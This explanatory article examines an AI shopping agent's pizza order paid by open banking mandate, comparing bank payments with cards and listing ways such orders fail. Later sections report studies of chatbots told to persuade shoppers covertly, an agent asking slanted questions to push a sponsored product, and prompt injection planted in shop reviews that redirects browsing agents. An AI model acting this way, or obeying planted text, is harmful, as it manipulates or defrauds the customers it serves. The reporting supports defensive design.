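The usual protection against a duplicate payment is an idempotency key, which marks a repeated request as a copy of the first. Papa Johns' software should create the key when the customers confirm, save it with the order and reuse it for every retry. TrueLayer can then return the result of the original payment instead of making another. Requests from TrueLayer to the bank carry a similar key, which the open banking standard requires the bank to recognise for 24 hours. After that, looking up the original payment is safer than resending the request.

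The key only works if fixed code controls it. A customer who types "did that go through?" could prompt the model to request payment again, and if each request generated a new key, TrueLayer would treat the two requests as separate payments. Tying the key to the order prevents the duplicate payment. Customers who want nine more pizzas place a new order, which gets a new key.

While the result is uncertain, the agent should tell the customers the payment is pending. If it told them the payment had failed, they might pay by card instead, and TrueLayer's key cannot stop a duplicate on a card network. Meanwhile, the software can check the payment's status or wait for the webhook. For an order of about £30, Papa Johns could reasonably start cooking once the bank has accepted the payment, and take the small risk that the money never arrives.

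TrueLayer has not published results for refusals, timeouts or repeated requests, or said whether the pilot tested them. The reported order went smoothly, so it does not show how the agent would have handled a failure.

### How much the customer approves

The companies in the pilot also had to choose how much to leave to the agent. *The three levels of agentic autonomy* (Hilali, 2026) describes the options. Hilali, a senior product strategist at TrueLayer, published it in August, three months before TrueLayer announced the pilot. The pizza examples in the table are illustrative.

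| Level | What happens | A pizza order at this level | Hilali's assessment in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent-assisted | The agent helps the customer choose, and the customer pays | The agent suggests nine margheritas, and the customer goes to the checkout and approves the payment with the bank | Possible with Pay by Bank |
| 2. Agent-directed | The agent proposes a purchase, and the customer approves it with one tap | The agent fills the basket, the customer taps "yes", and the payment goes out under the mandate | Possible soon, with Bank on File |
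| 3. Agent-autonomous | The agent buys within rules that the customer set earlier | The agent orders lunch for a monthly meeting without asking anyone | Not yet possible; needs suitable VRP mandates and clearer regulation |

Hilali illustrates one-tap approval with the example of booking a wedding band. The agent finds a band that is available and within budget, then asks whether to pay a £200 deposit. The customer taps yes and doesn't have to visit the bank's app, because a mandate with that site is already in place.

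The pizza order fits this second level closely. The agent made suggestions, the customers confirmed, and the payment followed under an existing mandate. Faisal and Monitor both report that the confirmation came before the payment. Monitor's headline says that AI orders and pays "by itself", and Daily The Patriot says that the agent completed the order "automatically". Both descriptions make the pilot sound closer to the third level than it was.

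The pilot appears to go further than the prototype TrueLayer had in July. TrueLayer's *Pay by Bank x agentic commerce* presents that prototype as a demonstration of what real-world agentic commerce could look like. The pilot used a named retailer, Papa Johns, and the customers apparently got their pizzas.

The bank takes no part in one-tap approval, so the tap gives less protection than it seems to. The bank checks the mandate, which is the same whether or not anyone taps "yes". TrueLayer's sample request has a field for whether the customer is present, but the bank cannot verify what the merchant enters there. Papa Johns could therefore move from the second level to the third by removing the confirmation from its software, and payments would still pass the bank's checks. Customers who want to approve every order have to trust the merchant to keep asking them.

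### What full autonomy would have needed

Full autonomy would have needed little new payment technology for repeat orders from Papa Johns alone. The existing type of mandate would be enough if, for example, a customer asked for nine mini margheritas at noon on the last Friday of each month, for no more than £40. Papa Johns would have to store the instruction, start the order at the right time and decide what the agent may do if the price rises or the pizzas run out. It would also need clear evidence that the customer had agreed to let the agent buy without confirmation.

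Hilali cites survey figures that suggest some demand for this. In one study, 31% of UK shoppers said they would let an AI agent shop for them, as did 45% of those aged 18 to 34. More were open to it for cheap, routine purchases, at 56% for meal delivery and 63% for cinema tickets, but openness fell sharply above £100. These figures are best read as rough indications, because TrueLayer sells the payment method that Hilali recommends and people may not do what they tell a survey they would.

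Hilali also reports that 76% of consumers consider it important to set strict boundaries before an agent acts, such as spending limits on product categories. A mandate does not restrict which goods the agent can buy, so Papa Johns' software would have to enforce a rule such as "pizzas but no desserts".

For a group with dietary requirements, one-tap approval looks like the better choice. It takes a second and gives the customers a chance to notice mistakes, such as too many pizzas or none for the person who can't eat cheese. Full autonomy makes more sense for an order the same people have already placed several times.

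Hilali points out that a Bank on File mandate is between a customer and one merchant, so an agent that could choose among pizzerias would need a mandate of its own or one that covers several merchants, and the current framework does not yet support this. The technical standard already allows mandates without a fixed payee, so the remaining work is largely on contracts and rules.

Enforcing a budget across several shops is also difficult. In Hilali's wedding example, the agent may spend up to £500 per merchant and £2,000 in total on five categories, from flowers to favours. With a separate £500 mandate for one merchant in each category, the banks would allow £2,500. Someone would have to keep a running total and stop the agent at £2,000. If the agent's own software did this, the customer would lose the bank's independent check.

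## Choosing between a bank payment and a card

A card would avoid the need for a separate mandate with each shop, because one card works at almost every online merchant. Papa Johns could also have let its agent charge a saved card, without a VRP agreement with Lloyds or NatWest. TrueLayer argues that bank payments suit agents better. But Visa and Mastercard are also adapting their systems to agents, so a fair comparison has to include these new products as well as ordinary saved cards.

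### How an agent pays by card

The crudest method is to give the agent the card number, but anyone who obtained that number could try to use it elsewhere. Card networks avoid this by using a token, a substitute number that only the network can match to the real card. Phones already use tokens for contactless payments.

Mastercard Agent Pay extends this to AI agents. The customer registers a card with an agent and receives a token that works only for that agent. When the agent buys something, the shop gets the token, and the network passes the request to the bank that issued the card. Mastercard says that only verified agents can start these transactions. The request can also include data on what the customer wanted, including the basket's contents, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts.

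The shop and the bank need a reason to trust that data. Mastercard and Google therefore developed Verifiable Intent, a specification for a cryptographically signed record of the customer's instructions. Altering the record would invalidate the signature. The software vendor AgentLair (2026) describes a chain of three parties, in which the bank vouches for the customer, the customer gives the agent permission, and the agent proves it is acting within that permission. The format also allows part of the record to be hidden, so a shop could check the basket without seeing the customer's monthly budget.

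For the pizza order, the record might show that the customer approved nine mini margheritas from Papa Johns for £31.50, the illustrative price used earlier. Mastercard distinguishes purchases like this, where the customer approves the basket, from more autonomous ones, where the shop can use the record to decide whether to ask for confirmation. If eleven pizzas arrived, the record would show how many the customer had approved. It would help less if the agent had misheard "nine" and the customer had approved the wrong basket without reading it.

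Mastercard published the specification in March 2026 and planned to build it into Agent Pay in the following months, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*. Coulson noted that Agent Pay was live in the Asia-Pacific region by July. Agents had already made card purchases before the pizza order.

Visa launched its Agentic Ready programme in Europe, including the UK, on 17 March (Visa, 2026) and extended it to Asia Pacific and Latin America on 29 April. In the first phase, banks test agents' payments with selected merchants, so a bank that has joined does not necessarily offer the service to its customers. The news site DIGIT lists Santander, HSBC UK, Revolut, Nationwide and Barclays among the participants. HSBC and Barclays are presumably also UKPI shareholders, so the big banks seem to be preparing for agents to pay both from bank accounts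 and by card.

### What the merchant pays

Papa Johns has not published its card fees, and neither it nor TrueLayer has said what the pilot payment cost. Published estimates still allow a rough comparison.

UK Finance's *Open Banking Payments Commercial Model* (2025), the banking trade body's proposal for VRPs in online shopping, says a large merchant pays around 25p to accept a £60 debit card payment. Frontier Economics' *The Commercial Model for Variable Recurring Payments* (2025), which Open Banking Limited commissioned for the first wave of VRP uses, gives card fees by merchant size, but its data are from 2018. Both papers' figures for the cost of commercial VRPs are estimates. Noda, a payments company, gives what UK merchants typically pay for open banking payments in general.

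| Payment method | Published fee | Cost on £31.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card, large merchant (UK Finance) | About 25p on £60 | 13.1p, if the fee is proportional |
| Card, turnover above £50m (Frontier) | 0.25% to 0.4% | 7.9p to 12.6p |
| Card, turnover £10m to £50m (Frontier) | 0.7% | 22.1p |
| Card, turnover £380,000 to £10m (Frontier) | 1% | 31.5p |
| VRP for online shopping, basic protection (UK Finance) | 7.1p plus 0.10% to 0.21% | 10.3p to 13.7p |
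| VRP for online shopping, card-like protection (UK Finance) | 13.2p plus 0.05% to 0.23% | 14.8p to 20.4p |
| VRP for first-wave uses, large merchant (Frontier) | 15p to 23p | 15p to 23p |
| Open banking payments in general (Noda) | 20p to 50p, or 0.1% to 1.0% | 20p to 50p, or 3.2p to 31.5p |

Which card row applies to Papa Johns depends partly on whether the company negotiates for all its branches or franchisees make their own arrangements. Some merchants also pay a separate firm to connect them to the card system, which can add as much as about 1%. The card figures exclude any extra charge for agent tokens or signed records.

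Small purchases such as pizza are difficult for commercial VRPs because much of the fee is a fixed amount per payment. Frontier found that, for large merchants, first-wave VRPs would mostly cost more than cards on payments below £50. UK Finance's market forecast implies an average online purchase of about £83, well above the price of nine mini pizzas.

UK Finance assumes that very large merchants, including food delivery companies, would want to save at least 20% before adopting a new payment method. On a card fee of 13.1p, that means paying no more than 10.5p. A VRP with basic protection just meets this target at the lowest fee in the table, while one with card-like protection costs more than the card. For a large pizza chain, the saving therefore seems to depend on customers giving up most of the protection a debit card offers. A small change in either fee could change this result. A merchant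 that pays 1% on cards would save money with either kind of VRP.

Papa Johns reported a bigger saving from its existing Pay by Bank option. Lindsell, its product manager, said in Russell's 2025 announcement that the option was lowering payment costs by more than 40%. That would save about 5p on a card fee of 13.1p, or 9p on a fee of 22.1p. But customers approve those payments one at a time, and banks must let providers start them and can't charge the providers for it.

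Banks can charge for commercial VRPs. The FCA and PSR describe a centrally set access fee for UKPI's first phase, and UK Finance puts it at 3p to 6p per payment. A fee of that size would cancel out most or all of a 5p saving, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what an agent's payments would cost.

### Speed and refunds

Simoneschi says agents will choose the fastest way to pay, but a card and a bank payment take about the same time for the customer. Card payments can take several days to reach the merchant, according to UK Finance, whereas Faster Payments usually takes seconds. Getting the money sooner helps a restaurant's cash flow, but it doesn't get the pizzas to the customer sooner, because the kitchen can start cooking once the bank has authorised a card payment.

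Refunds are a clearer benefit for customers. The Paypers' *Papa Johns rolls out Pay by Bank in the UK* lists instant refunds as an advantage of the existing Pay by Bank option, while card refunds often take days. With either method, Papa Johns first has to agree to the refund.

### Who enforces the limits

TrueLayer's best argument is that the customer's bank refuses a payment over the agreed limit before any money moves. Coulson contrasts this with saved cards, where the customer usually lets a merchant charge the card later and the bank doesn't enforce a limit agreed in advance. If an agent books premium options when the customer asked for the cheapest, the customer will probably have to dispute the charge afterwards.

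The contrast holds for ordinary saved cards but is much weaker for the new agent products. Mastercard's data for agent purchases include transaction limits, and AgentLair counts eight types of limit in Verifiable Intent, including lists of approved merchants, amount ranges and total budgets. Cards may also offer some controls that a mandate lacks, since Mastercard's data include the contents of the basket and a single card budget could cover every pizzeria the agent uses.

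However, a limit in a signed record works only if someone checks it and refuses any payment that exceeds it. A shop could enforce a maximum of £40 per order, but not a budget of £100 a month across several shops, because it sees only its own sales. The customer's bank, the card network or the company behind the agent would have to track the total.

Mastercard's descriptions emphasise giving merchants information and an audit trail more than who must refuse a payment. In its newsletter on agentic commerce, Mastercard says the decisive challenge is turning customers' instructions into "enforceable constraints before money moves", which suggests that this work was unfinished. With a VRP, the open banking standard already requires the bank to refuse payments that break such constraints. TrueLayer therefore still has an advantage, but a smaller one than its comparison with saved cards suggests.

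TrueLayer's point about card details has weakened more. A customer can set up a mandate without sharing a card number, but an agent token also keeps the number from the agent and the shop. The bank payment is still better than letting an agent type a real card number into a checkout page. UK Finance also expects VRPs to carry less risk of fraud with stolen details, because the customer's bank sends the money instead of the merchant collecting it.

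### What a card customer can do if the pizzas never arrive

A spending limit does not help when a £31.50 order never arrives, because the payment was within the limit. If the customer paid by debit card and Papa Johns refused a refund, they could ask their bank for a chargeback, the card networks' procedure for reversing a disputed payment. According to UK Finance, chargeback covers problems including fraud, missing or faulty goods, misdescribed goods and cancelled services. The bank returns the money and usually recovers it from the merchant's payment firm.

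Chargeback comes from the card networks' rules, so it is weaker than a legal right, and the merchant can contest a claim. It also works poorly for some agent errors. If the customer wanted nine pizzas but the agent ordered eleven and eleven arrived, the goods match the order.

A customer who pays from a bank account can complain to Papa Johns and rely on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires goods to match their description and be of satisfactory quality. They also have the same statutory right as a card customer to a refund of a payment they did not authorise. But if Papa Johns refuses to refund a missing order, the next step may be the small claims court, where the fee could be more than the pizzas cost.

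Lindsell lists eliminating chargebacks among the benefits of Pay by Bank. UK Finance estimates that chargebacks cost an average of 9p per debit card transaction, and some merchants complained to it about "friendly fraud", in which customers dispute genuine purchases. But honest customers also lose the protection that chargebacks give them, and Noda concedes that this may be a nuisance.

Credit cards offer stronger protection under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which makes the card provider jointly liable with the seller for a breach of contract or a misrepresentation. It applies to items with a cash price of more than £100 and no more than £30,000. A £3.50 mini margherita doesn't qualify, and neither does an order of thirty for £105, because the limits apply to the price of each item.

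Section 75 would matter far more for a £600 laptop than for a pizza. Neither debit cards nor bank payments offer an equivalent, so a credit card would be the safer choice for an expensive purchase from an unfamiliar shop. Using a buyer's agent could weaken this protection if the company behind the agent took the customer's money and then paid the shop, because section 75 normally requires a direct link between the customer, the card provider and the seller.

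### The dispute rules for commercial VRPs

UK Finance says UKPI's first wave has no added purchase protection because it covers low-risk payments. However, Open Banking Limited's *cVRP Rulebook v1.0* has a section on transaction disputes, and Mondaq's *UK Payments Initiative launches new open banking recurring payments scheme* reports that UKPI intended to include dispute processes from the outset. Such a process can correct a payment taken twice but still not help a customer whose pizzas arrived cold.

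UK Finance proposed that the scheme adopt one of two models for online shopping. "SIP+" builds on the limited protection of today's single immediate payments, and "debit card efficient" is a cheaper version of chargeback. The table shows how each would apply to the pizza order.

| Problem | Debit card | SIP+ | Debit card efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pizzas never arrive | Chargeback | Claim against Papa Johns only | Claim through the bank |
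| The pizzas are faulty | Chargeback | Claim against Papa Johns only | Claim through the bank |
| The merchant goes bankrupt before delivering | Chargeback | Covered; the payment initiation provider is liable | Claim through the bank |
| Estimated cost of the protection per payment | 9p | 0.8p | 6.3p |

To keep costs down, the "debit card efficient" model could require stronger evidence and make customers wait after a purchase before starting a dispute. SIP+ is cheap mainly because it covers so little. Its bankruptcy cover is valuable for a holiday booked months ahead, but is of little use for food that should arrive within the hour.

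Merchants in UK Finance's survey preferred protection like that of current open banking payments, but customers may want more. For purchases between £20 and £100, UK Finance assumes that 29% of customers using a saved debit card would switch to VRPs under SIP+, compared with 50% under the card-like model. These percentages are industry expectations based on desk research and the opinions of UK Finance's members, not measurements of customer behaviour.

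UKPI was still discussing the question in September, and the companies in the pilot have not published the dispute terms they used. The customers presumably depended on Papa Johns' refund policy. That is probably good enough for pizza from a chain that wants repeat business. Card-like protection would matter more once agents start buying from shops their customers have never heard of.

### Competition with the card networks

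TrueLayer also argues that bank payments can preserve competition as agents do more of the shopping. Customers at an ordinary checkout can choose from several payment methods, but when an agent is buying, the choice may depend on which methods its developer has built in. Coulson worries that the card networks will shape this choice through technical standards, noting that Visa and Mastercard jointly chair the payments working group of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body developing standards for agents.

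The Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2026) found that merchants and their payment firms lacked adequate information about the fees. The regulator's July decision requires the card networks to be more transparent and to improve how they govern pricing. It gives them four months for the pricing part and does not cap the fees. The BRC, a retail trade body, presents UKPI as a way to make bank payments a practical alternative to cards.

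TrueLayer would profit from this competition, so its case for regulatory support deserves the same caution as a card network's case for relying on cards. But its argument could still be right, and merchants would have more bargaining power if agents could use both bank payments and cards.

Simoneschi's prediction that agents will choose the cheapest and most secure method is harder to accept. The pilot did not test it, because the customer had already linked a bank account for the agent to use. A merchant's agent also works for the merchant, which might prefer a cheap method even when a card would protect the customer better.

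Banks have mixed incentives too. When a customer pays by debit card, the merchant's side pays the customer's bank an interchange fee, which Frontier puts at 0.2%, or 6.3p on £31.50. Under UK Finance's basic-protection scenarios, the bank would receive between 3.2p and 6.6p for a VRP. Before costs, the bank would therefore gain at most 0.3p by moving the customer away from the card, and could lose about half its income from the payment.

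### Shopping around with a bank mandate

The pizza order avoided the hardest technical problem because the agent sold for only one merchant. A buyer's agent that compared five pizzerias would need five mandates. If the buyer split £100 a month equally among them, each mandate would allow £20, too little for a £31.50 order. Giving each mandate the full £100 would raise the possible spending to £500 a month, the same problem as in Hilali's wedding example.

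Coulson suggests a mandate with the agent's platform that covers a range of merchants the customer has approved. This could be done through a new type of mandate or guidance from regulators. Because the payee would no longer be fixed, the mandate would need another safeguard to stop a manipulated agent from paying a fraudster.

A list of approved pizzerias, with one budget for all of them, looks like the most sensible replacement. The bank could still independently check the list and track the total. The industry would still have to agree on who vets the merchants and who pays if a fraudulent one gets onto the list. Cards have an advantage because they already work across merchants, and the limits in Verifiable Intent can narrow that access.

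### Labelling payments made by agents

Because open banking payment data have no marker for agents, a payment to Papa Johns could look the same on a bank statement whether the customer used the website or the agent. A customer who noticed an unfamiliar £31.50 payment would have to ask Papa Johns whether the agent had made it.

Banks may also mistake an agent that orders at 3 a.m. for a thief, and without a marker for agent payments they cannot learn what normal agent behaviour looks like. Coulson wants banks, payment processors and agent platforms to agree on standard identifiers. UK Finance is examining a "Know Your Agent" framework for checking that an agent has permission to act before a payment goes through.

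A yes-or-no field would help, but the bank would have to trust whoever filled it in. A signed identifier would be more reliable and could also show which company runs the agent. Because the Verifiable Intent specification is open source, open banking firms could in principle adapt it, but they would then be relying on a Mastercard design. That is awkward for anyone who wants bank payments to develop independently of the card networks.

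### Where each method works

Almost every major online merchant already accepts cards. Coulson says Pay by Bank is growing, with 40 million UK payments a month and merchants such as Amazon, eBay, Ryanair and Just Eat. But even where a merchant offers Pay by Bank, an agent may still have to send the customer to the banking app. UK Finance reports that single immediate payments, which customers approve individually, make up 92% of UK open banking payments.

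Merchants also told UK Finance that they would need nearly all banks to support commercial VRPs, and some doubted that the banks' connections would cope with peak demand. If the connections failed on a busy Friday evening, a pizza chain could lose far more in orders than it saves in fees.

Papa Johns can manage this risk by offering VRPs to customers of the banks that support them and keeping cards for everyone else. The developer of a buyer's agent has less freedom, because the agent needs a method that works at whichever pizzeria it picks. For now, the developer would do better to start with cards and add bank payments where merchants accept them.

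## How an order can go wrong within the limits

The bank checks each payment against the mandate, but it doesn't see which items are in the order. It would approve £31.50, the illustrative price used earlier, for the nine mini margheritas the group wanted or for nine pizzas that none of them can eat. A spending limit caps the cost of a mistake but doesn't make one less likely, so Papa Johns' software and the customer have to catch it.

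No published account mentions an error in the pilot. The failures below are ones that any checkout of this kind could have.

### Misunderstood requests

"There are nine of us and we'd like margheritas" could mean nine mini pizzas or three large ones. A good agent would ask which. If an agent guesses wrong, the total may look odd, which gives the customer a chance to notice the mistake.

However, many misunderstandings don't change the total, so a customer who checks only the price will miss them. If mini pizzas all cost the same, nine pepperoni ones would also come to £31.50. The total would also be the same if the agent sent the right order to the customer's previous office or booked it for the wrong evening.

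The remedy is a confirmation screen that lists the items, sizes, quantities, address and delivery time. The shop's software should fill it in directly from the basket. If the language model writes the summary, it may repeat an earlier mistake, and the customer would approve "nine margheritas" while the basket holds something else. A few minutes to correct the order before the kitchen starts would help people who tap "yes" without reading.

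### Missed allergies

A missed allergy is the most serious of these failures because a refund cannot undo the harm, and the mistake does not show up in the payment. Customers in the pilot told the agent their dietary requirements, but nobody has published how it handled them.

The model can fail to meet a dietary requirement in several ways. It might search for vegetarian pizzas when someone has said they can't have milk, and offer a margherita. It might account for the allergy at first but not after another person changes the order. Or it might answer based on typical pizza recipes, which may differ from the branch's.

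A confirmation screen that doesn't repeat the allergy is a warning sign. The software should store the allergy with the order and check every later change against the shop's ingredient records. UK food businesses have to tell customers which of 14 listed allergens their food contains, so the data should exist. Someone with a severe allergy should still phone the branch, since a list of ingredients cannot rule out traces from a shared kitchen.

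An agent told to finish the purchase may also take missing information as a sign that the item meets the user's requirements. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a safeguard against this. The shopping agent is told that the user wants the item bought and doesn't want to be contacted unless truly necessary. A second, cheaper model sees only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, not the instruction to buy. If it finds the information insufficient, the software lets the agent do no more than ask for confirmation. A customer who said "no nuts" would then get a question whenever the menu didn't mention nuts, however firmly they had told the agent to complete the order.

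### The same order twice

The idempotency key stops the shop from charging twice for one order, but it doesn't stop the same request from being placed as two separate orders. If a customer's connection drops after they confirm, they might open a new chat, repeat the request and receive eighteen pizzas. Two colleagues who share a linked account could also duplicate an order without knowing it. In either case, the bank would allow both payments.

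A duplicate order shows up as two order numbers and two equal payments a few minutes apart. Before taking payment, the shop's software should look for a recent order from the same account with a similar basket and address. If it finds one, the agent can ask whether the customer wants a second order. The software shouldn't block the second order outright, because some customers will need more pizza for a party. The check should be in fixed code because a new chat may start with no memory of the old one.

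### Upselling by the shop's agent

Papa Johns would lose money and goodwill from most of these mistakes, but it would gain from an upsell. If the agent persuades the group to add £8 of side dishes, the payment rises from £31.50 to £39.50, still under the illustrative limit of £40 per payment. Papa Johns' software probably has the customer's limits from the set-up, so a shop could choose offers that bring the total to just below the maximum. Withholding the limits from the model would make this harder.

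There is no sign that Papa Johns' agent pushed anything on the pilot's customers, who got one of the plainest pizzas on the menu. But an experiment with human shoppers shows how effective a persuasive agent can be. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive. They had designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored without telling most participants. Some people used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

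| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

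Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, but the instruction to persuade made a larger one. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% when the researchers added labels was not statistically significant. Most people in the persuasion groups noticed no bias.

The harm is less clear. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep theirs. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. The books were also free, so the experiment tested whether a chatbot can steer people between products and provides little evidence on whether it can get them to spend more.

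An agent can also steer customers through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers choosing between two products. GPT-6 Sol asked each shopper one question about their preferences, and then a recommender that didn't know which product was sponsored made the choice. With neutral questions, the recommender picked the sponsored product for 16 of the 40 shoppers. Telling GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from a sale, but that it should remain helpful, changed nothing. Telling it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and not its rival's raised the number to 28. As a result, twelve shoppers got a worse product and none got a better one.

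A pizza agent that asks "Stuffed crust or extra cheese?" uses the same method, because the question leaves out the ordinary base. Li's test was small and used artificial shoppers, but it suggests that the shop's instructions matter more than the fact that the shop profits. Papa Johns has not published its agent's instructions.

Items the customer never requested are the easiest sign to spot. The agent should add an item to the basket only after the customer agrees to it, and the confirmation screen should mark the items the agent proposed. Labels had little effect in the book experiment, so a link to the full menu with prices would probably help more than a notice that some suggestions are promotions.

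### Whose agent it should be

Papa Johns' agent decides which pizzas to mention first, which questions to ask and whether to bring up a discount. Papa Johns has no reason to have it mention cheaper pizzerias. Neely calls such an agent "a sales channel with better manners". Simoneschi of TrueLayer presents this as a benefit, saying merchants want to "keep control of the customer experience".

A merchant's agent still has advantages. It can use the live menu, the branch's stock and the shop's allergen records, and it needs a mandate for only one payee. If the order goes wrong, the customer has one company to complain to. A pizza chain also depends on repeat business, which limits how hard it can sensibly push extras such as garlic bread.

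Tannenbaum (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* that selling and advising are different jobs, and that a shop's agent can sell honestly. It should respect the buyer's firm requirements, answer the actual objection, recommend buying nothing if nothing fits, and offer only actions it can carry out. Tannenbaum works for a company in this business, but these standards are reasonable. Recommending no purchase is the hardest to expect from an agent that the seller pays for.

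A buyer's agent could compare five pizzerias, apply the same dietary requirements to each and report that the cheapest one delivers too late. Comparisons like this are more useful when the purchase is expensive and the shops are unfamiliar. But the agent needs wider powers to make them, including permission to pay several merchants, and it has to read pages written by sellers who want the order.

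The agent may also reveal too much about its user. It needs to know about the user to shop well, but Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers can infer from an agent's description of its user how much that user would pay. An agent that tells every pizzeria it is catering for a law firm's client event may be quoted a higher price. It would do better to reveal only the order, the postcode and any allergies.

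An agent that acts for the customer may also be disloyal, since the company behind it could take money from sellers. Sally Hubbard argues in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026) that policymakers must ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent works for a company. Papa Johns' agent can easily meet the second condition by carrying the company's name, but a general assistant that earns commission on some pizzas would have to explain more to its users.

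For a cheap order from a chain the customer has already chosen, the merchant's agent seems better, because comparing alternatives would help little and the mandate can stay narrow. For a laptop or a holiday, a buyer's agent would be worth its extra risks if it chose well.

### How well agents choose

Microsoft researchers and a colleague at Arizona State University tested this in a simulated market (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). Agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search, ask about the menu, receive offers and pay. It had to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

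Each purchase was scored as the order's value minus its price, and an unsuitable order had a value of zero. The researchers set the value of a suitable order at twice the average price of the items. If nine mini pizzas cost £31.50 on average, a correct order at that price would score £63 minus £31.50, or £31.50, and an order that lacked one required item would score minus £31.50. The scale suits food orders with allergies well, since one dangerous pizza makes the whole order a failure even if the other eight are suitable.

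GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when the researchers supplied the three best matches, but did less well when they had to search for themselves. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 in the restaurant market also cut the customers' total score by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

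One likely reason is that the agents usually accepted the first offer they received instead of waiting to compare. They did this 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from cutting its prices. A rule in the agent's software, such as waiting for three offers or two minutes, might prevent much of this.

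Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied in more detail how agents choose a product. They built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, for categories from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels, in 500 versions per category. Because the changes were random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. The table shows how each change would affect a product that an agent otherwise picked 10% of the time.

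| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose advertised products and much more likely to choose those the shop endorsed. All three favoured products in the top row. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it, and telling the agents to ignore position barely helped. In a separate test with otherwise identical products, GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper one about 9% of the time. However, the newest models in the study almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand, so these biases have less effect when customers state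 what they want.

Newer models have replaced those in both studies, and some of the findings are out of date. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared the results with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did, and a low position did less to reduce a product's chance of being inspected. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning effort. A company that runs its shopping agent at the lowest effort to save money may bring back a bias that higher effort largely removes.

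Sellers' wording can still strongly affect which product a model chooses. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products, added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials, six of the sentences or framings each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the price increases that cancelled them out ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

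Those trials used headphones and coffee machines. If the same percentages applied to a £31.50 pizza order, the right sentence from the seller could add between 50p and £6.74 to the price. At most, the customer would pay £38.24, which the bank would approve under a £40 limit. A claim that thousands of people bought a product can be useful information, so paying the premium may not be entirely a mistake. The study also relied heavily on older models such as GPT-4o. Neither of these 2026 studies repeated Microsoft's test of first offers, so it is unclear whether current agents now wait for other offers.

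### Hijacked agents

Prompt injection is an attempt to replace an agent's instructions rather than to influence its judgement, as sales talk does. An attacker writes text that looks like a command and plants it where the agent will read it, for example in a product review. The attack can work because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and may fail to tell them apart.

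Papa Johns' agent probably gives attackers few openings, since it needs to read little beyond the customer's messages and the company's own menu. A buyer's agent that reads reviews from five pizzerias gives them many more. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents in a working copy of an online shop, where attackers could change only what a real reviewer or seller could. The researchers combined two browsing agents with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran 3,168 attacks. Attacks hidden in the shop's content succeeded about 42% to 69% of the time.

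Attacks aimed at the user worked in roughly half of the runs. They are hard to notice because the agent usually still completed the original task. The customer gets the pizzas they ordered and a confirmation, but the agent has also bought something else or passed on their address.

Resistance to manipulation varies greatly between models. In Microsoft's simulated market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any kind of manipulation, while prompt injection often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. Anthropic's system card (its report on safety tests) for the newer Claude Opus 5 lists prompt injection among the areas that improved most over Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15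 attempts fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5.

These figures come from different tests, so the drop from 42% to zero doesn't measure progress. The browser result is for Anthropic's own software, and a shop that builds an agent on the same model may not have the same protections. Even 2% would be too high for a system that relied on the model alone, because one planted review can reach every agent that reads the page.

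A mandate with a fixed payee stops a hijacked agent from sending money to a stranger, but other kinds of damage remain possible.

| What a hijacked agent might do | Does the fixed payee stop it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Send money to a stranger's account | Yes | The bank's check is enough |
| Order unwanted pizzas from Papa Johns | No, as long as they are within the limits | A confirmation button that the model cannot press |
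| Send the customer's order to another address | No | A separate check, such as a login, for any new address |
| Reveal the customer's address or past orders | No | Keeping data that the order doesn't need away from the model |

The delivery address is easy to overlook. A thief who cannot redirect the money might still redirect the food, and the payment would look normal. This would be a nuisance with pizza, but thieves could make a regular income by doing it with phones sold under a similar mandate.

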